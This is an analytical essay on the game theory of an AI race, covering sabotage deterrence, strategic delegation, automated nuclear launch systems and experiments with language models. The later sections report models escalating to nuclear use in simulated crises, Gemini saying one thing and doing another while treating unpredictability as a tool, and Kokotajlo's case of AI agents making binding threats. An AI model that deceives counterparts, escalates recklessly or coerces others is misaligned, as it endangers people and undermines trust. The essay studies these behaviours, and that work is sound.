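The more B fears A's project, the more danger of war it will accept, and the more convincing its threat of sabotage becomes. Fear of AI makes a threat to race less convincing, because in the same model a player will race alone only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 9 per cent. Sounding calm about AI therefore makes a government's threat to race more convincing and its threat of sabotage less so. Only the wish not to lose makes both threats more convincing.

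B's threat to sabotage A's project might restrain A even where a threat to race would not. Suppose that the project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and that sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. A gains 0.45 points on average if B does nothing and loses 0.5 if B sabotages the project, so A should give it up once it thinks sabotage is more than 47 per cent likely. This holds whether or not a second racer would have added to the danger.

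A rival that could race on equal terms has less reason to attack. If the danger is 5 per cent whether one state races or both do, B loses only half a point on average by racing, so it would prefer racing to sabotage if sabotage had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a war. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable from a state that can't catch up. Bessent says that China is many years behind in chips, which might put it in that position. But Chinese models are, by some measures, as capable as American ones.

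### Red lines, detection and escalation

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, makes the fullest case against MAIM. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think a saboteur could instead spoil a single training run or threaten the power supply. The dispute then depends on how well a state can protect its projects. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to agree not to, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

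They also doubt that hardening would work. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. That cost seemed prohibitive in 2025 but is less so now that Meta alone plans to spend a sizeable fraction of it on computing in a single year. The delay would still matter to anyone in a hurry.

It is also unclear when to attack. The clearest danger sign that Hendrycks and colleagues name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do research on AI without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of one system, each working at 100 times human speed. But AI takes over research task by task, and Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so a state that waited for an obvious moment to attack might never see one.

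Schelling's slope has no definite edge either, and it suggests a partial answer. A racer that doesn't know which step will provoke an attack may stop sooner than one that knows exactly how far it can go. But this works only if the racer notices the warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which would help to conceal sabotage. An attack that looks like a software fault may delay a project, but it doesn't deter anyone. The racer might also blame a real fault on its rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened. So the secrecy that makes the low rungs safe to use also makes them poor warnings. That is a problem for a scheme that depends on each side's readiness to attack being common knowledge.

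Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be good enough to justify starting a war. Rendall and colleagues' point that nobody can count AI like missiles supports him. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is secretly trying to build superintelligence, and that B's spies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it were and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Only about a third of their alarms would be true. If B puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, it would accept a 23.5 per cent risk of war to stop a project it was sure about, but less than 8 per cent after such an alarm. The strength of B's threat therefore depends heavily on how good its spies are and how well the rival can hide its work.

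Inspections could help states tell a dangerous AI project from ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand access to each other's data centres for this purpose. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing any secrets. But states would agree to inspections only if the threat were credible. And if Tan is right that reliable monitoring would destabilize the end of a race, an inspection that found a rival close to success might provoke an attack.

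Mazarr thinks the most serious objection to MAIM is that it would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail because the victim could always retaliate. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first. This is close to Ellsberg's old concern that governments might launch their missiles because of a doubtful warning. MAIM also rewards speed and secrecy, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block the attack.

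The comparison is a little unfair to MAIM. Disabling a data centre leaves the victim's nuclear weapons untouched, so the attacker still has strong reason to keep the attack limited. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAD would continue alongside MAIM. The Cold War's peaceful end may also owe more to luck than Mazarr suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues insist that rational actors must control dangerous AI, which leaves no room for a madman strategy. Their threat comes with a promise that a state which drops its dangerous project can keep its other data centres. A rival wouldn't trust that promise from a leader who might attack even after concessions, as happened to Saddam Hussein. Under MAIM, a government has to seem willing to risk war over one kind of project and reasonable about everything else.

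Mazarr proposes replacing MAIM with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents, for instance by protecting power grids and hospitals. This makes sense if progress is as gradual as he expects, though he concedes that a single, sharp threshold could change how leaders think. The plan offers less protection against a rival whose carelessness endangers everybody, because such preparations may not help much against an AI system that nobody can control. It also gives up the leverage that Hendrycks and colleagues hope will secure inspections.

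The two sides also disagree about whether MAIM already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default, meaning that the great powers are already in it, whether or not they realize it. Mazarr replies that most reports of official Chinese thinking contain no sign that China expects a sudden, decisive defeat. If he is right, China has little reason to sabotage anything yet, and MAIM is a forecast that would come true only if Chinese leaders came to believe that winning the AI race would bring decisive victory.

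### Which threat would a rival believe?

Few people would doubt an American threat to keep racing, since American companies are already racing, they expect to profit, and the government has told them to stay ahead. But to make China hold back, the United States would also have to promise Chinese leaders that it would then hold back too, or that an American victory would be safe for them. Bessent has ruled out the first, and Amodei's essay, which calls for continued chip restrictions, won't have reassured them about the second. China would therefore be no better off for complying, so the threat is more useful for encouraging investors than for making a rival yield.

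Whether a state believes a threat of sabotage would depend on the rung. Any intelligence service would believe that its rivals might spy on AI laboratories or interfere with a training run. A small country without nuclear weapons might well believe a threat of missile strikes, and Iran has had its nuclear facilities bombed. An American president would probably doubt that China would fire missiles at Texas to stop a training run. But his doubts should shrink if he believes his own slogan, because a state facing total defeat might run the large risks in the right-hand column of the table. Chinese leaders could make the threat more plausible by continuing to warn about loss of control. Trump would find it harder to claim that he would risk war over the dangers of a technology he calls almost completely good, although he could say that he would risk it to avoid losing.

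The threats also differ in what happens when they fail. If China ignores an American threat to race, the United States races, as it was going to do anyway. If either country ignored a threat of sabotage, the other would have to attack or be exposed as bluffing. It could start with mild measures, following Schelling's argument for threatening a risk of war rather than war itself, but the racing country might tolerate those for a long time.

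Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, so there is no direct test. The mildest step on the escalation ladder, copying a rival's models, may already be in use. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. Such copying helps a country that is behind keep up, which gives it less reason to attack.

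Chip controls are the closest thing to sabotage that Washington has openly tried. Like sabotage, they are meant to hold a rival back, but they carry a much lower risk of war. They don't seem to have made China yield. Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, and he thinks this is because China is building its own chip industry. Asia Times reports a consensus in China that further curbs will only push Chinese firms harder towards self-sufficiency.

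## What changes when the decision is delegated to a reckless agent or a machine?

A government that dreads war will struggle to persuade a rival that it would risk one over a data centre. But it could delegate the decision to a person who dreads war less, or to a machine programmed to accept a higher risk of it. Economists call it strategic delegation when someone gains a bargaining advantage by giving a decision to an agent with different preferences.

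In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that after a road accident, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. He also explained why extortionists employ thugs and sadists. Hurting a victim who has refused to pay brings in no money, so a businesslike extortionist might not bother, but the victim can easily believe that a sadist would.

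### Hiring someone who would rather crash

Suppose A and B are equally cautious drivers. Each gains 1 point by winning, loses 1 by yielding alone, loses 10 in a crash and gets 0 if both yield. If they drive themselves and play the mixed equilibrium, each loses 0.1 points on average. Now A gives his car to a delegate who would lose only half a point in a crash. The delegate would rather crash than yield alone, and would rather win than have both yield, so he goes straight whatever B does. If B can see who is driving and knows that A can't take the car back, B yields and A gains 1 point, though A is as cautious as before.

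B can hire a delegate too, so the decision to hire is another game of chicken.

| | B drives himself | B hires a reckless delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives himself** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **A hires a reckless delegate** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A should hire the delegate only if he thinks there is less than an 11 per cent chance that B is doing the same. If both hire one, the cars collide and each owner loses 10 points. Each delegate loses half a point, which is too little to change its choice.

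A partly reckless delegate can leave A worse off than having no delegate. A delegate who would lose 2 points in a crash is much more willing to risk one than A is, but he would still swerve if he were sure that B was going straight. In the mixed equilibrium, B goes straight half the time against him, and A loses 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.1 without a delegate.

The more reckless delegate has a different weakness, because B can bribe him. Crashing is only half a point better for him than yielding, so a private reward worth slightly more than half a point would persuade him to swerve. B would gladly offer it, because winning is worth 2 points more to B than yielding.

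The same idea applies to companies. In 1985 the economist John Vickers showed that a firm may earn more profit if its manager aims for something other than maximum profit. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed the point in 1987 with a model in which owners choose how to reward their managers.

Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is 40 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the owners run the firms themselves, each makes 10 units and earns 100. Now one owner hires a manager and pays him a bonus for output, so that he behaves as if every unit were worth 6 more than it is. His firm makes 14 units, and the other cuts back to 8 because the price has fallen. The profits are 112 and 64, ignoring the manager's pay. If both owners offer the bonus, each firm makes 12 units and earns only 72. Each owner earns more by offering the bonus, whatever the other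 does, so both offer it and earn less than if neither had.

Fershtman and Judd found the opposite when firms compete by setting prices. When one firm cuts its price, its rival has a reason to cut too, so the owners want managers who care less about sales, and both firms earn more. Chicken resembles competition over output, because toughness makes the other side back down. In a stag hunt, toughness makes the other side tougher, so the best delegate is someone the rival trusts not to race.

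### Secret delegates and delegates who are easy to sack

A reckless delegate doesn't help A if B doesn't know about him, because B's choice can't depend on an appointment he can't see. If B is going to yield, A could have gone straight himself. If B is going to stand firm, the delegate crashes when A would have swerved, which leaves A 9 points worse off. A therefore never gains by secretly hiring someone more reckless than himself, and B has no reason to suspect that he has done so. The economist Michael Katz showed in 1991 that a contract rivals can't observe often fails to commit the person who signs it.

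A public appointment may not be enough either. A could announce that he has hired a madman but privately tell him to swerve at the last moment, so the threat works only if B believes there are no such instructions. B may still guess correctly if A had some other reason to hire a reckless person, such as that person's talent.

A's threat is also weaker if he can recall the delegate. If B stands firm, A will take back the wheel and lose 1 point by swerving rather than 10 by crashing, unless sacking the delegate would lose him more than 9 points. A driver who feared crashing as much as A does would need a forfeit of the same size to bind himself. B can also ignore the delegate and appeal directly to A.

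The appointment doesn't have to be completely irrevocable, because A might not be able to reach the wheel in time. B should give way if he thinks there is more than an 18 per cent chance of that, the same limit as on the icy road. But A is also in the car, so if B misjudges the odds and stands firm, A runs the same risk.

### Boards, voters and generals

A company's board chooses a chief executive to act for the shareholders, and rivals can see whom it has chosen. Share options can make him reckless even if nobody intends it, because they pay a great deal if the company wins and nothing if it loses or collapses. His options therefore give him no reason to prefer a loss to a collapse. This applies to bankruptcies and lawsuits but not to a catastrophe that would kill him too. To get the same recklessness about such a catastrophe, a board would have to find someone who thinks the danger is small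 or the prize enormous.

Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, but it isn't always easy. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The board had complained about his candour, not his appetite for risk. Still, a rival counting on a frightened board to stop him would have learned that the board might fail. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Neither company's rivals seem to have given way because its chief executive is hard to remove.

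Voters who are afraid of war might choose a leader who isn't, hoping he will get better terms from foreign governments. Elections meet two of the requirements for delegation, because the appointment is public and usually lasts for years. But a leader decides on every issue, so voters can't appoint someone who is mad about only one, the kind of madman McManus thinks most useful. Candidates also have reason to act tougher than they are, so foreign governments may discount what they see in a campaign. And in Schwartz's experiments, seeming mad hurt a leader at home, so voters who chose him for his recklessness might not keep him. It would be hard to show that any electorate has made such a choice on purpose.

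American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). An adversary may find a threat more credible if a lower-ranking officer could carry it out, because the officer might worry less about retaliation. But the officer could still refuse, and Eisenhower can't have intended his instructions to frighten Moscow, because they were secret.

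### The Dead Hand

Retaliation would not deter a machine unless somebody programmed it to take retaliation into account, and private rewards would not influence it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system is therefore closer to a discarded steering wheel than any public threat, alert or human delegate. They add that people would still have to design the system and switch it on, and might keep the power to override it.

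During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership was working. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, rather than firing the missiles itself.

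Dead Hand was a poor tool for brinkmanship. It could act only after a nuclear attack, so Moscow couldn't use it to threaten anyone over Berlin or any other dispute. Moscow also kept it secret, and as argued above, a secret delegate can't make anyone yield. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet government makes the same mistake with a doomsday machine it hasn't yet announced. The secrecy makes more sense if the purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who is sure that his country will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch missiles on a doubtful warning, the danger that worried Ellsberg.

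Some writers want the United States to build its own Dead Hand, because new weapons leave less time to respond to an attack. Critics reply that machines make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American strike that wasn't happening, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that fit their suspicions, and its results contributed to the 1983 war scare.

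### Does automation make a threat more frightening?

No government has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. At first he doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and all respondents answer questions about this ambiguous threat.

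The respondents then read a version in which Putin orders that Russia immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and half read that an artificial intelligence system would launch the weapon automatically, with a computer having the final say. In both cases, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on.

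The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Mentioning nuclear weapons made a large difference by itself. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it was 35 per cent after the ambiguous threat and 56 per cent after the explicit threats. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Respondents who read that a computer would decide put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the computer group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of the Putin group.

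But respondents also put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO complied, more than 13 points higher. If a machine adds 12 points to the danger of defying Russia and 13 to the danger of complying, it adds no new reason to comply. Respondents still became more willing to comply. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that the higher perceived chance of nuclear use explains over a quarter of this effect, so other causes, such as horror at the idea, may also contribute.

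In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz ran a second survey, of about 1,060 members of the public. They removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible. Its effect on willingness to defy Russia was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant. This fits the theory that delegation is a weaker commitment when the owner might overrule the delegate. But the two surveys used different people, and neither directly tested the effect of an override.

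The third experiment, in October 2024, is the most relevant because its respondents were 117 British members of Parliament. Each of them considered all three threats.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
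| Chance of nuclear use by mistake | not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought the computer was practically no more likely than Putin to carry out the threat, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the computer, a difference of roughly ten MPs. Their own estimates of the danger don't explain this, since they thought complying would reduce it by about 12 percentage points with Putin and about 11 with the computer.

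Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can reason with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that a doomsday machine would make it easier to excuse backing down to the public. Both are plausible, but the study needs repeating because the result depends on about ten politicians.

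One problem is that the experiments skip the hardest step, finding out whether the system is on. Respondents learned from reliable spies that it was. A real government would have to find out for itself, and a machine that its owner has quietly switched off may look the same from abroad as one that is still running. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the threat.

The explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made the public more afraid of it, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a coercer may enjoy the benefits at once and face these drawbacks years later, which would tempt an impatient leader. They oppose building such systems and suggest international limits. They list China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having already made policy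 commitments to limit the role of AI in nuclear command.

### How do AI models play chicken?

The computer in these experiments follows a simple rule and launches if it detects certain aircraft or missiles. A government or company might instead hand decisions to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model judges each situation as it comes, so a rival would want to know how it behaves in a game of chicken.

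*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about dangerous situations, 379 of which have the payoffs of chicken. Each model read a story from one player's point of view and recommended an action, then did the same for the other player without access to its first answer. In the chicken stories, the models recommended restraint to both players 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did so 97 per cent of the time, and Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model, only 27 per cent.

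A model that nearly always advises yielding is helpful if both sides take its advice, but it makes a poor delegate against an opponent who knows this. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended standing firm to a given player in at most about 3 per cent of the stories. B, who would lose 10 points in a crash, does better going straight whenever the chance of meeting a firm opponent is below 10 per cent, so he would go straight every time if he knew he was facing Opus.

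Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by telling six of the models that the other side had committed to the cooperative action, which in chicken usually means swerving. In some versions the other side had promised this in a message, and in others it had signed a binding contract. In the chicken stories, the models often responded by going straight. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent after messages and 38 per cent after contracts.

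Going straight is the right move against a driver who has committed to swerving. The crashes happened because both sides heard the same promise and took advantage of it. The result suggests that the models respond to what they learn about a rival's commitments. Cobben and colleagues don't report the opposite case, in which the rival has committed to going straight, so their results don't show whether a model would then swerve.

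#### One sentence can make a model reckless

Fernández Domingos and Han, who ran the AI race experiment with pairs of people, have since worked with a larger team to give the same game to language models. The danger falls only on the player who takes the risk, so the other player's recklessness is no reason to yield, but the results show how readily the models gamble. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model chose Unsafe development in the first five rounds.

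| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Individual people varied far more than separate runs of the same model. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's runs followed the same cautious pattern, which would make it easier to predict than a person. Claude Sonnet 5, like the people, responded most to the opponent's last move. GPT-5-nano responded little to that move and seemed to respond more to its own position in the race.

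But an owner could change this behavior with a short instruction. Pham and colleagues gave the models personas on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious persona to the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a taste for gambling had barely predicted their choices.

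These figures may not carry over to real decisions. Before the race, Pham and colleagues tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22 per cent of the time. When they described the same game with different stories and code letters, the choices sometimes changed. They therefore call their results exploratory and don't claim that a model's Unsafe choices reveal a settled attitude to risk.

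#### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The closest test of brinkmanship is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which paired GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. They played 21 games, including three in which a model faced a copy of itself. On each turn, each model announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose its actual move from about 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, without telling the opponent.

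Eight of the options gave ground to the other side, from a small concession to complete surrender. No model picked any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest choice any model made was to go back to the starting position, which happened 6.9 per cent of the time.

Threats rarely made an opponent ease off. The other model reduced its own level of violence only 25 per cent of the time after a move at the nuclear level, and 18 per cent of the time after the use of a battlefield nuclear weapon. All three models used such weapons in most of their games.

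| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Turns on which its reasoning treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

Gemini came closest to a madman strategy. Its private reasoning described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait", and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It won four of twelve games, fewer than either rival.

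Claude did better by doing what it announced when the stakes were low, then going further than it announced once they rose. This stopped working when there was a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

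GPT-5.2 looked harmless in games without a deadline. Its opponents learned that it would hold back and took advantage. When a deadline made defeat final, its highest level of escalation in a typical game rose from nuclear posturing to threats against the enemy's homeland. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war because accidents built into the game pushed its already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

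Payne's 21 games are limited evidence. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the madman talk may be a model following its assigned role. Losing a simulated war also has no further consequences for a model, whereas a head of government would be thinking about his own cities. Newer versions of all three models have since been released.

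### A steering wheel or an icy road?

Two of these studies tested GPT-5.2. As an adviser in short stories about games of chicken, it recommended restraint to both sides 97 per cent of the time. As a leader facing a deadline in Payne's crises, it used nuclear weapons in every game. A rival relying on its record in one setting would have badly mispredicted its behaviour in the other, as Claude did.

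A machine can work like a discarded steering wheel only if the rival can foresee its behaviour and its owner can't change it. A simple launch rule could come close, but today's language models fall short on both counts. When Cobben and colleagues asked some questions five times, the models gave their usual answer 92 per cent of the time. But adding numerical payoffs to the stories about chicken and the prisoner's dilemma cut the share of cooperative outcomes by about 11 percentage points, and a real crisis would never repeat the wording of a test.

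An owner can also make a reckless model cautious by rewriting a sentence that the rival never sees, which puts the rival in the position Katz described. The supplier may even withdraw the model, as happened with two of the fifteen models in the chicken study before the researchers could retest them.

Handing a crisis to a language model is more like driving on ice than throwing away the steering wheel, because neither the owner nor the rival can rule out a crash. That risk may frighten the rival into yielding. But as with a leader who seems mad about everything, the rival may doubt that a concession would make it safe. Payne found that his models pressed on more often than they stopped to consolidate their gains, which would give a rival more reason for doubt.

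One possible advantage of a machine over a human delegate is that its owner can copy it. If A published the model and its instructions, B could run them through thousands of simulated crises and see that the machine wouldn't swerve, which nobody can do with a general. But B would still have to check that the published version was the one in charge and that A couldn't overrule it. B could also use its copy to search for a message that would make the machine give way.

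## Why does this undermine restraint when everyone knows the danger?

People who know the danger ought to find restraint easier than people who dismiss it. If two companies both think that a race would probably end badly, and each knows that the other thinks so, each can hold back and expect its rival to do the same. That expectation doesn't have to be strong, because in the stag hunt described earlier, a company holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 35 per cent likely to do so.

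But where looking reckless gives an advantage, or people think it does, that expectation is hard to maintain. Companies and governments have a reason to hide their fear. Organisations may put unafraid people in charge, each side may rush to commit itself before the other does, and the others may follow the least careful developer. All of this can happen among people who agree about the danger.

### Fear becomes hard to admit

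A company that admits to being terrified of its own technology shows its rivals that it might give way. In the chicken case, one racer creates a 5 per cent danger. A company that thinks two racers would create a 25 per cent danger yields to a racer, but one that puts the figure at 12 per cent doesn't. So a frightened company does better if its rivals think it is calm. Since frightened companies then have reason to sound calm, rivals can't tell them from confident ones by their statements. This undermines mutual restraint, which depends on frightened companies recognising each other.

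However, people who want everybody to slow down and governments that threaten sabotage have no reason to sound calm. If the contest is a stag hunt, as most of the published models suggest, a frightened company should also admit its fear at once, because it wants joint restraint most. Several heads of AI companies did so in 2026.

This is a good reply to the claim that everybody will understate the danger, but it doesn't make the warnings reliable. In the stag hunt, a company that intended to race would still want its rival to hold back, because it loses 0.65 points on average if it races alone and 2 if both race. It would therefore give the same warning as a company that meant it. Suppose B thinks A is 30 per cent likely to hold back. If A would say it was frightened whether or not it planned to race, B's estimate stays at 30 per cent after the warning, and B races even though A may have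 been ready to stop.

### Unafraid people end up in charge

An organisation can acquire a bold leader without wanting one as a bargaining tactic, because estimates of the danger vary widely even among experts. Suppose a board wants to race, and only people who put the danger of racing alone below 9 per cent will agree to lead the work. If each candidate has a one in ten chance of thinking that, a board that interviews ten has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The others decline, resign or lose influence. The decision then falls to someone with a low estimate, who is more likely than most to have underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom and colleagues described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many people can take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

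There are signs of this in the industry. Tan points to May 2024, when the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI safe, resigned and the company disbanded the team. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in 2026 also fits. But resignations are reported more often than cases where a worried researcher stays and wins an argument, so these examples can't show how strong the tendency is.

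The industry's best-known leaders also don't fit the theory well. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Amodei, who calls for a slower pace, runs one of the most successful companies. These people weren't fearless, and some founded their companies instead of persuading a board to appoint them.

These leaders seem to trust themselves to be careful. Tan gives Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as examples of leaders who justify their speed by claiming that they would handle the technology better than their rivals. This belief underlies his saviour premium, which makes fear a reason to hurry. Organisations may therefore select people who fear everyone else's AI, which is nearly as bad for restraint as selecting people who have no fear at all.

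### Each side hurries to commit first

When both drivers can throw out their steering wheels, they are already playing a second game of chicken over who does it first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that the pressure to commit first could lead clever agents into disaster. He was thinking mainly of future AI systems.

He assumes agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their present options. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a threat it believes, unless it worries enough about its reputation. So whoever has to adapt to the other's commitment loses. An agent goes first, regardless of clock time, if it binds itself before learning what its rival has done and the rival learns of this before deciding. An agent that stops to study its rival may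 therefore discover a commitment it will have to yield to. Each has a reason to commit while it knows little, though both would do better if both thought first.

The result can be a war between agents that both mean well. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying by different standards of fairness. Suppose they must divide 100 units of computing power, of which B can use at most 50. John Nash's standard picks the division that gives the largest product when the two shares are multiplied, which is 50 each. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's standard divides the units in proportion to the most that each system could have had, so A gets 67 and B gets 33. If A has bound itself to fight for 67 and B for 50, their demands exceed the supply by 17 units, and they fight even though each believes it asked only for its fair share.

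A company does something similar if it signs a contract with ruinous penalties for delay. It would want to sign before the safety tests came back, since a bad result might frighten it into yielding. Caution largely means waiting for information, so a cautious player tends to let its rival commit first.

Human organisations can't bind themselves very firmly, however. Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, and companies renegotiate contracts all the time. Committing early is also pointless against an opponent who never gives in to threats. Kokotajlo accepts that devastating threats are fairly rare among people, but replies that an AI could make one simply by altering its own code, and that other agents may find some AIs hard to retaliate against. He also considers the objection that an agent silly enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other silly arguments and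 be harmless. He hopes this is true, but wouldn't count on it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could protect itself by committing before it modelled its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between two commitments, such as those 17 units, from escalating into disaster.

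Among the companies and governments of 2026, the incentive to appear reckless looks like a weaker threat to restraint than hidden fear or mistrust. It would become a serious threat if they let machines that could make binding commitments bargain for them.

### The least careful developer sets the pace

Suppose the danger depends only on the least careful developer. A more careful developer could relax its precautions a little without making a catastrophe more likely, and would improve its chance of winning. So it relaxes them until it is as careless as the least careful one. It does this even though it fears a catastrophe as much as before, because its extra caution doesn't make it safer.

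In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the economist Mattias Polborn models developers who each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Polborn proves that in any equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, all the developers choose the same looseness, even if some want to win far more than others. Which levels are stable depends only on the preferences of the developer most eager to win.

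Maximum looseness is always stable, because nobody gains by being the only careful one. Whether any safer level is stable depends on three things. Let *N* be the number of developers, *v* the value of winning to the keenest one (as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe), and *a* how strongly looseness pays. With two developers, one that is 10 per cent looser than its rival wins 57 per cent of the time if *a* is 3, and 95 per cent if *a* is 30. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest stable chance of a catastrophe is

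1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)*av*)),

provided that the risk can rise that high at all.

| Developers | Value of winning to the keenest | How strongly looseness pays | Lowest stable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 30 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 30 | 32% |

In the first row, both developers may think a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If just one of them starts to want victory five times as much, the danger more than triples, and the other goes along even though its own preferences haven't changed. The danger is worse in the fourth row, where both developers still care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning, but end up with a 42 per cent chance of disaster because a small edge nearly always decides the contest.

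A false reputation would be enough to undermine restraint. Suppose neither developer values winning above 0.1, but B believes A values it at 0.5 and therefore expects the 23 per cent level. B moves to that level, and A has to match it. Neither can now reduce the danger by tightening its own restrictions, so both stay there, although neither is as keen to win as B believed A to be.

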